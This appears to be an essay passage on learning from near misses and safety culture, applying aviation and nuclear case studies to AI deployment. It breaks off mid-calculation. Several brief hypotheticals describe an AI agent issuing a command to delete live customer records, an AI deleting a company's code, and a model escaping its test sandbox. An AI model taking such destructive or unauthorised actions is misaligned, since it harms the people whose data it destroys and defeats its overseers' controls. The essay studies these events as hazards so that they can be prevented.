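# Learning from near misses in AI deployment: can safety cultures detect harm before it occurs?

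## What a near miss is and how an organisation could learn from one

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance or because a late safeguard worked. Airlines, railways, nuclear plants, chemical works and hospitals collect reports of such events and study them, hoping to remove a danger before it injures anyone. The method appeals most where accidents are rare and very costly, since nobody wants to wait for enough crashes to learn from. In recent years researchers have proposed it for artificial intelligence (AI) as well, both for developers, who build AI models, and for deployers, who put them to use. (One company may be both.)

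The proposal assumes that near misses resemble accidents closely enough for an organisation to learn about accidents from them. It also assumes that the organisation will hear about near misses and act on them. Safety researchers have argued over both assumptions for decades.

Suppose someone puts a pan of oil on the stove, falls asleep, and wakes to the smoke alarm in time to turn off the heat. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon*, a bulletin for chemical plants, advises staff to treat every successful activation of a safety device as a near miss, because the device might have failed. A near miss is one kind of precursor, which is any event or condition that forms part of a path to harm, whether or not harm came close. Other precursors in the kitchen could include a habit of cooking when exhausted or a weak battery in the alarm. If the kitchen had burned, the fire would have been an incident,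 which is an event that caused harm or crossed a safety boundary.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to clear out a test database. The agent holds a password that also opens the live customer records. It issues a command to delete those records instead, but a permission check blocks it, making this a near miss. The password's excessive access is a precursor, as is any habit among the engineers of approving the agent's commands without reading them. A completed deletion would be an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list a similar case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

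An event can be both an incident and a near miss. Developers test models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. If a model escapes but damages nothing, the escape is an incident because the model crossed a safety boundary, and it is also a near miss because the model could have done damage.

A workshop definition in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) limits precursors to events in the chain that leads to an accident. The organisers chose this narrow sense so that participants could discuss how an organisation looks for precursors without treating the organisation itself as one. For AI this leaves out too much, because a bad password policy or a rushed launch schedule may matter more than any single event. Wei and Heim include such conditions in a sequence. A hazard is a condition inside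 the system, a situation is a hazard exposed to the outside world, and a situation may lead to a near miss or a harm event. Databases and laws differ on whether an event without harm counts at all.

Whether anyone follows up the blocked deletion depends on the company's safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people notice, report and act on danger. An engineer who finds the blocked command in a log can report it or ignore it. That choice will depend partly on what colleagues did last time and what happened to them afterwards.

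### Five steps from warning to action

A warning prevents harm only if someone sees it, recognises it as a warning, reports it and escalates it to a person with authority, who then acts on it.

Older industries have drawn up similar chains. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003), which followed more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites, sets out seven stages so that a site can identify which ones it handles poorly. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) adopts another seven-part scheme, by the Dutch safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf, which runs from detecting an event to checking whether the repair worked.

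Each step can fail. The log may record the blocked deletion without anybody reading it. AIChE warns plant staff not to rely on shift logs and instrument records alone to communicate a near miss, because plants produce so much data. Automatic monitors help, but they don't catch everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. An engineer who does read the entry may take it as proof that the permission check works, an error that psychologists call near-miss bias. An engineer who sees the danger may feel that reporting it would be admitting carelessness. The report may then go to a team that can't change the password policy, or to a manager who can but puts it off because of a launch on Friday.

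Modest losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that staff see 80% of warnings, recognise half of those they see, report half of those they recognise, escalate 70% of the reports, and act on 70% of what they escalate. The share of warnings that lead to action is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.098,

or about 10%. Perfect monitoring would lift the first figure to 1 and the result only to about 12%. Raising recognition from 0.5 to 0.8 would do more, and bring the result to about 16%.

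How much ten warnings of the same danger improve an organisation's odds of acting depends on whether they are judged independently. If each warning goes to different people who judge it afresh, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − 0.098)¹⁰, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one leads to action is about 64%. But if all ten go to one person, that person might dismiss them all for the same reason, such as that the model always does this in testing. The ten warnings would then succeed or fail together, and the chance of action would stay near 10%.

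Most real organisations will fall somewhere between the two. If everyone shares the same understanding of the danger, right or wrong, while the other four steps vary independently from warning to warning, the chance is about 44%. A large number of reports is therefore weak protection unless some reach people who might understand the danger differently.

### Do near misses and accidents share causes?

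Acting on near misses prevents accidents only if the two share causes. Safety researchers call the assumption that they do the common cause hypothesis, and it goes back to H. W. Heinrich, author of *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a disabling injury. A triangle showing these figures, with the harmless accidents at the base, became one of the best-known diagrams in industrial safety.

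Later counts gave different proportions. Bird, who worked for the Insurance Company of North America, analysed about 1.75 million reports from 297 companies and found that for each serious injury there were ten minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents without visible damage. German records suggested about 70,000 near accidents for each fatal one. Many safety managers nevertheless took the triangle to mean that reducing the number of minor incidents at its base would reduce the number of serious ones at its tip.

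As Wright points out, this confuses two claims, one about how often events of each severity occur and one about why they occur. The triangle is only about the first. The ratio of slips to deaths could hold for years even if the two had no causes in common.

Heinrich's separate evidence on causes was thin. He assigned a single cause to each of some 50,000 accidents, apparently by himself and without checking whether a second reader would agree. He found much the same main causes for major, minor and harmless accidents. Later editions dropped the analysis, and the 1980 edition, written with Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos, rejects its conclusion. In that edition's figures, electricity accounts for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary ones. Handling materials accounts for 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of the most serious cases.

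The most damaging criticism came from industries where accidents can be catastrophic. In a 1993 analysis reviewed in Wright's thesis, Tinline and Wright found little or no correlation between chemical plants' lost-time injuries and their escapes of dangerous material. The safety researcher Andrew Hale saw why at a Dutch chemical plant, where almost all the injuries happened away from the chemical process, to people walking around the site or using the stairs. A plant could halve its falls without reducing its risk of an explosion. A count of a chatbot's small factual errors is probably just as poor a guide to the risk that an agent deletes a database.

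Hale proposed replacing the single triangle with many, one for each type of accident. An organisation could then learn about explosions only from near misses that could have led to one. On the railways, for example, when a driver passes a red signal, the result depends largely on the track layout and on whether another train is near. The same lapse of attention may be harmless at one signal and kill people at another, so the harmless case does provide information about the fatal one.

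Someone still has to identify the near misses that could have been grave. In the confidential reporting system that Wright helped to run for British railways, staff who reported an incident also rated how bad it could have been, and about a third of the reported incidents were rated potentially fatal. The administrators tried their own rating scale and found it unreliable.

Wright also made one of the few direct tests of the hypothesis, using 240 events from one British train company, of which 17 involved deaths or injuries, 25 involved damage and 198 were near misses. Wright assigned 750 causes to these events, each from a list of 21 types, and compared the proportions of each type across the levels of severity. Eighteen types showed no significant difference. The other three were more common in the serious events than in the near misses.

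| Cause | Share of causes in deaths and injuries | Share in damage | Share in near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors from lack of knowledge | 10.2% | 8% | 2.3% |
| Procedures | 16.6% | 12% | 6.9% |
| Training | 7.7% | (no difference found) | 0.7% |

Wright reasonably called this "qualified support". There were so few serious events that the test could easily miss a real difference. Wright also set a strict significance threshold to allow for the number of comparisons; at the usual threshold, two of the four broad groups of causes would also have differed. Managers had investigated the serious events, whereas most of the near misses came from drivers' own reports. That may explain the three differences, because managers tend to look for faults in training and procedures, and people often cannot tell that they acted on a wrong belief. If so, a reporting system that relies on the people involved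 will tend to miss the causes they are least able to recognise.

Wright and van der Schaaf (2005) published a comparison of this kind from one British company in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry*. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses among Dutch trains that had passed red signals. Both tests concern railways, and the second covers only one type of event, where Hale would expect the hypothesis to do best. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, restated the hypothesis for aviation to say that near misses and accidents may share a network of influences rather than a list of separate causes.

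Even where near misses and accidents share causes, learning from near misses may not improve safety. Woodier (2023), in *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses*, reviewed 125 articles on healthcare and 108 on other industries, and interviewed safety staff in both. Woodier found no evidence that such learning had improved safety in healthcare, and little that it had in other industries. This is partly because the benefit is hard to measure, since companies change many things at once and serious accidents are rare. Authors often assumed the benefit by citing the common cause hypothesis. The method is therefore a plausible and widely used one to recommend for AI, but its benefit is largely unproven.

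### High-reliability organisations

The better evidence that organisations can stay alert comes from close observation of a few that seem to. From the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company with a nuclear plant. These were high-reliability organisations, meaning that they ran hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect. On the carriers the researchers found a strict hierarchy that loosened under pressure, so that a junior sailor who saw a danger on deck could stop a landing.

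Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this and related research into five principles:

- Preoccupation with failure: staff treat small errors as signs that something larger may be wrong.
- Reluctance to simplify: they distrust the first convenient explanation.
- Sensitivity to operations: managers keep in touch with what front-line work is really like.
- Commitment to resilience: the organisation practises recovering from errors it did not foresee.
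- Deference to expertise: in a crisis, decisions pass to whoever knows most, whatever that person's rank.

In one story from this literature, a seaman on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in, and reported it. The ship's airborne planes were diverted to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the seaman received a formal commendation. All five steps worked, and everybody on board learned that reporting their own mistakes could earn them praise.

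In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason argued that a safety culture needs a reporting culture, in which people are willing to report their own errors and near misses. He argued that they will do so only in a just culture, where the organisation punishes recklessness and concealment but not honest errors. Reason rejected a general amnesty because he thought staff would not respect a system that excused a colleague's recklessness.

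Designers of reporting systems have to turn this into rules. Wright advises against promising immunity to anyone who reports, since everybody near an event might then rush to report it to gain protection, which would distort the data. The British railway system had a weaker "no-blame" rule, under which a report did not lead to discipline but the employer could still punish the same act if it came to light another way. A just culture bases discipline on the conduct itself, which is fairer but requires somebody to judge what was reckless, and a worried employee may not trust that person. Wei and Heim cite research in which fear of reprisal persisted even where reports were anonymous.

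### The objection from normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some technologies no safety culture would be enough to prevent disasters. *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes these technologies as both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to step in. Where a system has both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure. Extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact. Of the five steps, Perrow's objection bears mainly on recognition, because staff see thousands of anomalies and can pick out the fatal combination only afterwards.

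In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan doubts the later steps. He studied the records of the US nuclear weapons command, which looked like a model of high reliability because it had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. He found a long series of close calls. Officers had reasons to protect their careers and units, secrecy kept lessons from spreading, and reviews often blamed an operator or praised the safeguards. One safeguard also created a hazard. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base. In 1968 a bomber on that mission crashed nearby with nuclear weapons aboard. If one had detonated, commanders might have mistaken it for an attack.

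La Porte replied in 1994 that the Berkeley group had never promised freedom from accidents. He said it had described how certain organisations kept their failures so rare, which was worth knowing even if that record didn't last. This is a fair answer to Perrow, whose theory doesn't specify how often normal accidents happen. A practice that reduces disasters from one a decade to one a century is valuable even if disaster is in some sense inevitable. The reply is a weaker answer to Sagan, because an organisation that hides its close calls, even from itself, can look highly reliable until it fails.

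Recent writers on AI draw on both sides. Wei and Heim accept Perrow's view that severe incidents are inevitable over time, and they argue for reporting on that basis, because if testing before release cannot catch everything, somebody has to learn from what happens afterwards. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, accept that failure is normal and recommend Weick and Sutcliffe's preoccupation with failure, but would rather redesign a system so that the hazard never arises. They also warn that documents and drills can become rituals. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, are more pessimistic. They conclude from the *Challenger* space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX that an organisation can comply fully with every safety process and still produce a catastrophe, and that AI developers face the same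 pressures.

### The proposal for AI

Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed near-miss reporting for AI in 2023. The public learned about AI failures mostly from the media, which generally report harms after they have happened. Shrishak wanted developers, designers and deployers to have incentives to share cases in which somebody had prevented a harm, and suggested the airlines' voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reports as a guide.

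The idea of reporting AI near misses gained support in 2025. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, drew up a standard list of what an AI incident report should contain, and they count near misses as incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group, argued for reporting to government after a model's release and pointed to fields where officials already collect reports of near misses, injuries and malfunctions. Wei and Heim, who compared nine industries, also argued for learning from near misses because they are more common than harm, by up to 300 times in one healthcare estimate. But they doubted that aviation's approach would transfer to AI companies, which compete hard and share little about their models.

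AI failures can also be harder to notice than failures in a cockpit. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) observe that many AI failures look like ordinary work, and call for organisations to "institutionalize near-miss learning". A wrong but plausible answer sets off no alarm. If a reviewer happens to catch it, they correct the text and move on, leaving no record of the near miss. As of July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues knew of no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

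## Airlines: confidential reports and the 2025 Washington collision

The best-known system for collecting reports of near misses in US aviation grew out of the kind of accident that another crew had narrowly escaped. On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514, a Boeing 727, was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington. A controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 miles out, without giving a minimum altitude. The crew took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, and the aircraft hit a mountainside at about 1,670 feet. All 92 people on board died.

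The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the descent to a misunderstanding. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the crew believed the controller would not clear them until they were past all obstructions, while the controller expected them to follow the altitudes on their chart. The chart's side view covered only the last part of the approach, where 1,800 feet was safe. Its overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a stretch further out, which the captain noticed but thought did not apply to their course.

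Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same descent at the same place and landed safely. NASA later identified the airline as United. The crew looked at the chart again afterwards, realised what they had done, and reported it through an anonymous programme that their airline had started that January with a promise not to punish anyone. The airline's staff contacted the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would in future give the clearance nearer the airport and watch flights on radar when they had time. They also showed the chart to several of the airline's pilots, who all read it correctly. The airline decided that it had nothing to recommend to the regulator and sent a notice to its own crews.

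All five steps worked, but only inside one airline, and TWA's pilots never received the notice. The check on the chart was also weak, because having a few pilots read it at leisure could not show how a busy crew would read it in turbulence. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had heard about the general problem from both the Air Force and TWA, which had pointed out that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach". The FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report such unsafe procedures, and witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet because they feared punishment.

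### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA opened a reporting programme in May 1975, but it also writes the rules, punishes people who break them and runs air traffic control. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by AOPA, an association of private pilots, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had expertise in human error and no power to discipline pilots, to receive the reports. NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, with FAA funding.

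Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can file a report online or on paper. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read each report within five working days. They group reports about the same event, choose some for closer study, and may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA returns the strip at the top of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address, as proof of filing. Staff then remove any other identifying details, put the finished record in a public database and destroy the original.

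Filing also brings limited protection. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may still record it, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

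A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement. These terms are close to Reason's just culture, but they also give a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude a self-interested reason to file, which is the distortion Wright warned about on the railways. The database probably overrepresents errors that could lead to a penalty.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing procedure or a faulty navigation aid, the analysts send an alert to an organisation that could fix it. They send urgent alerts as bulletins and the rest as "For Your Information" notices, and NASA raises some of them in a monthly teleconference with the FAA. In 2023, they sent a notice that two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and an FAA office promised a correction by October. NASA cannot order such corrections. According to its *ASRS Database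 Online*, it also does not verify the reports it receives.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, put the average for 2025 at 11,000 a month. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, and controllers sent 3%.

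These totals are a poor measure of danger because they also depend on how willing people are to report. When the Air Charter Safety Foundation saw reported violations fall in its own programme during 2025, it warned that staff might be reporting less.

NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several major changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts crews to essential duties at critical stages of flight, and the training of crews to question one another. These examples are good evidence that reports can influence rules, but weaker evidence of how many lives the reports have saved. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

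### Did airlines learn from every near miss?

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, tried to measure learning from near misses directly, among US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used fixed-effects Poisson regression, a statistical method for counts of uncommon events that compares each airline with its own record over time, so an airline that was always safer than its rivals could not produce the result by itself. They defined a near miss broadly, as any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation", according to Georgetown University, where Dillon and Tinsley worked.

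Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses with obvious signs of danger, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings. They did not improve after near misses that looked harmless. According to The Enterprise, a business newspaper, these included faulty cockpit displays, poor handling of the aircraft as it slowed after landing, congestion on taxiways, false alarms, and even a crew member becoming incapacitated.

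The researchers concluded that airlines were overlooking useful warnings, which fits the near-miss bias that Dillon and Tinsley had studied in laboratory experiments. But if Hale was right that each type of accident has its own near misses, airlines may have had little to learn about accidents from some of the harmless-looking events, and would have lost nothing by ignoring them. The regression cannot easily distinguish ignored warnings from events that were never much of a warning. Madsen did not think the airlines were careless, and told The Daily Universe (2016), a student newspaper, that they paid more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world.

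Since then airlines have pooled far more data. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the FAA supports, combines voluntary reports with flight and radar data. It grew from 42 participating organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024. By then US aviation was much better equipped to find dangerous patterns than in 1974.

### The collision near Washington National Airport

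On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path down the river's east bank that crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the shoreline at the maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glidepath, and the gap was smaller over the water. FAA staff testified that they had not designed the helicopter routes to keep helicopters and planes apart, but most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed had assumed that the altitude limits kept them apart.

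In practice, controllers relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. That night, the helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported seeing the jet without having positively identified it. The helicopter was also flying too high, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

Near misses in the area were common. ASIAS analysts examined 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions, about 390 a month, when a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

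Many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine and within the rules, because radar does not record whether a pilot had agreed to keep the other aircraft in sight. The 85 are harder to dismiss, since a small error by either pilot could have caused a collision.

Pilots and controllers had also been describing close calls for years, and several organisations held parts of the record.

| Record | Period | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport | Who could see it |
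|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 of 16,116 reports | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 of 520 reports | FAA air traffic organisation, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 of 172,518 reports | FAA air traffic organisation, ASIAS |
| ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 reports | Anyone |
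| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 of 24 reports | Army |
| FAA flight tracks for Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet | FAA air traffic organisation |

(The 85 pilot reports and the 85 very close encounters are separate counts that happen to match.)

Pilots filed about 18 voluntary reports a year, a tiny fraction of what radar recorded, but the reports contained details that radar could not supply. One pilot landing on runway 33 told ASRS that a helicopter crew said they had the aeroplane in sight, then seemed to turn into its path. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, another pilot reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter and asked for better separation along the river.

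### Where the warnings stopped

The warnings got furthest in the control tower, where a group of controllers reported the danger in 2013 after a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet. They proposed to the tower's manager that Route 4 be moved east, over a highway and away from the approach to runway 33. One member of the group knew of no formal reply, while another recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that FAA management rejected the proposal. The idea came up again over the following years, but the NTSB could not obtain any documents recording the requests or the answers.

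In 2022 the controllers made a more modest proposal, to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart where pilots faced a higher risk of collision. They had chosen these from the FAA's automated reports of risky encounters, and one was where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The FAA's charting office rejected the proposal because its specifications used "hotspot" only for hazards on the ground. It did accept the same group's proposed changes to the helicopter zones, which were a response to noise complaints.

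Outside the tower, the failure tended to come earlier, in identifying the risk. Neither PSA nor the unions representing its pilots and the controllers had identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport. One reason is that a standard measure looked reassuring. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Near Washington National it gave 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7. But the system suppresses these orders below 900 feet during a descent, to limit false alarms, and helicopters on Route 4 had to stay below 200 feet. The measure therefore left out the part of the approach where airliners crossed the helicopter route. ASIAS had found some risk near two bridges further from the runways, but for the same reason could not detect it closer in.

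In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded its altitude limit at least once. The Army did not know this because it had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data for safety. Defence Department policy required one, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to pay for it. Helicopter operators also did not know when their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision alarm, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation on the NTSB's safety-data findings. An Army crew could therefore be involved in a near miss without knowing there was anything to report.

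Fear may also have reduced the number of reports. Price found that people in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues. The ASRS waiver only limits FAA action against a person's licence, so it does not stop a manager from damaging their career. But fear does not explain what happened to Route 4, because the controllers spoke up anyway.

Analysts produced the figure of 15,214 for the investigation, so it would be unfair to suggest that somebody at the FAA had seen it and ignored it. The analysts' first estimates conflicted with later ones, and the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. Only about one in 1,900 mandatory reports was relevant (90 of 172,518). A defender of Perrow could say that the pattern became clear only after the collision.

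The controllers' proposals are the best answer to that defence. The controllers had identified the site of the collision more than 11 years in advance, without needing the total. The case looks more like those Sagan found in the nuclear weapons command. The NTSB named the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to act on recommendations among the probable causes.

### Who was responsible for the route

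An FAA order required a regional director to approve each helicopter chart and review it every year. The FAA could not produce a record of any annual review for the Washington chart, and the NTSB found no evidence that the reviews had taken place. The FAA's air traffic safety office collected the encounter data, another office published the charts, and controllers handled the traffic, but nobody routinely added up the encounters on each route. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process that might have done so, by combining reviews of individual encounters with analysis of the overall pattern. It stopped using the process after three months to revise it, and had not adopted it nationally by January 2026.

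The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the collision. On 14 March 2025, about six weeks later, it removed from the charts the section of Route 4 that passed the airport, and by January 2026 it had decided to remove the whole route. The security reasons for keeping the route did not prevent the FAA from closing it after people had died.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists 50 new recommendations, including several on how warnings are gathered and shared. The NTSB wants the FAA to define close encounters, publish a database of where they happen, and notify the people involved while the data still exist. It also wants the Army to monitor its helicopters' flight data, and the Department of Transportation to convene an independent panel on the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organisation.

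A public database would make a cluster of near misses much harder to overlook, but it would not be enough by itself, because anyone could already read the ASRS reports about Washington. The recommendation that the FAA actually carry out its annual route reviews may matter more, since it would require a particular official to look at the evidence and decide whether to keep a route.

TWA 514 showed that one airline's narrow escape could remain unknown to other airlines, a problem that confidential reporting has largely solved since 1976. Such reporting has the clearest record of success when whoever receives an alert can fix the problem alone, as with the two charts that disagreed. Moving Route 4 was harder because the tower's manager would have had to take the change to a task force that included the military, the police and other helicopter operators, and then win the regional director's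 approval. Pilots and controllers could explain why the route should move, but their reports did not oblige anyone to start that process.

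## Nuclear power: measuring how close an event came to an accident

A count of close calls, like the one investigators made for Washington, does not show which of them nearly ended in disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to work this out for nuclear plants by estimating the chance that a past event would have gone on to damage the reactor's core. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the NRC set up this programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months before that accident, operators at a plant in Ohio had narrowly escaped a very similar one.

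### Davis-Besse, September 1977

The Ohio plant, Davis-Besse, had a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox, which also made Three Mile Island's. In these reactors, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply of water, the feedwater, absorbs it. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady. Its relief valve should open when the pressure gets too high and close when it falls.

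On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse 1 reactor was running at 9% power when a control system sent a false signal that shut a feedwater valve. According to the NRC data sheet *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Its control circuit lacked a relay. The operator shut the reactor down, but water kept escaping through the valve, and within six minutes the pressure was low enough that the water around the core could boil.

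Emergency pumps started to replace the lost water. But steam in the pipes was pushing water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose even though the reactor as a whole was losing water. The operators trusted the level and cut back the pumps. After 20 to 25 minutes they realised that the relief valve was open and closed a second valve, the block valve, which stopped the leak before the core was damaged.

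On 28 March 1979 the reactor at Three Mile Island lost its feedwater while running near full power. The relief valve again stuck open, the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling pumps. This time they took more than two hours to close the block valve, and about half the core melted.

### The memos in between

Babcock & Wilcox had sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to Davis-Besse for two days to find out what had happened. At a public hearing in July 1979, recorded in the *Transcript of Proceedings* (1979) of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, Kelly described what followed. After the visit, he told about 30 colleagues that the operators had cut back the pumps, and he did not remember anyone asking whether that had been the right thing to do. Bert Dunn, who managed the emergency cooling unit, later told Kelly that the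 same action could have damaged the core in different circumstances.

A month later Davis-Besse had another event involving the emergency pumps. Kelly went to see the company's simulator instructors, who said they taught operators to check level, pressure and temperature together before stopping the pumps. They could not explain why the crew at Davis-Besse had done otherwise. Kelly was reassured about the training but wanted the written instructions to match it. On 1 November 1977 he sent a memo to seven people, proposing guidelines for the plants and asking for their thoughts. None of the seven replied, and Kelly did not follow up. He had sent it as an ordinary memo, not through the company's formal system for raising safety concerns.

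J. F. Walters, who worked in the department that advised the plants, wrote back. Walters thought the operators had acted as they were trained to. If so, the instructors were mistaken about what their pupils had learned, and a crew at any similar plant might act the same way. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, later defended the Three Mile Island crew on the same grounds in an article titled *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

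In February 1978 Dunn sent two more urgent memos to another manager, Jim Taylor, asking the company to give operators clear instructions. The department that advised the plants worried that leaving the pumps on might overfill the system. In August its manager asked Kelly's manager to settle the matter, but nobody had done so by the following March, when the Three Mile Island accident happened. It was the next event that Babcock & Wilcox sent Kelly to investigate.

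The warning therefore got through four of the five steps and failed at the last. Several managers knew of it, but none had to decide by a given date, and the reasonable technical objection became a reason to wait. The repairs at Davis-Besse did not help other plants either, because they concerned only that plant's equipment. The NRC's data sheet lists a new relay, closer monitoring of the control system and plans for more alarms, none of which would have taught a crew in Pennsylvania to distrust the pressurizer level.

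### How the NRC scores an event

In 1978, before Three Mile Island, an expert group urged the NRC to analyse possible accident sequences and precursors as they appeared. This led to the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts start mainly from the reports that plants must file about certain faults and shutdowns, so the programme depends less than the airlines' system on people's willingness to report problems.

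Analysts use an event tree, a diagram that begins with something going wrong and splits into two branches at each safeguard, one where the safeguard works and one where it fails. The tree for Davis-Besse in 1977 has branches for the reactor's shutdown, the backup feedwater, the relief valve, the emergency pumps and whether the operator closes the block valve. Some paths end in severe core damage. To estimate how likely a safeguard is to fail, analysts use a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it.

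The analyst then treats whatever failed in the real event as certain to have failed, and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. This is the conditional core damage probability. Suppose that a plant has lost its normal cooling and has two safeguards left. A backup pump fails 1 time in 100, and if it does, the operators fail to start another one by hand 1 time in 50. If the two failures are independent, the chance of core damage is

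1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000,

or 2 in 10,000. As the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains, an event generally counts as a precursor at 1 in a million, as an important precursor at 1 in 10,000, and as a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000. The example is an important precursor, 200 times above the lowest threshold.

But suppose that whatever disables the backup pump also cuts power to the gauges that the operators need. Their chance of failing, once the pump has failed, might then be 1 in 2 rather than 1 in 50. The score becomes

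1/100 × 1/2 = 1/200,

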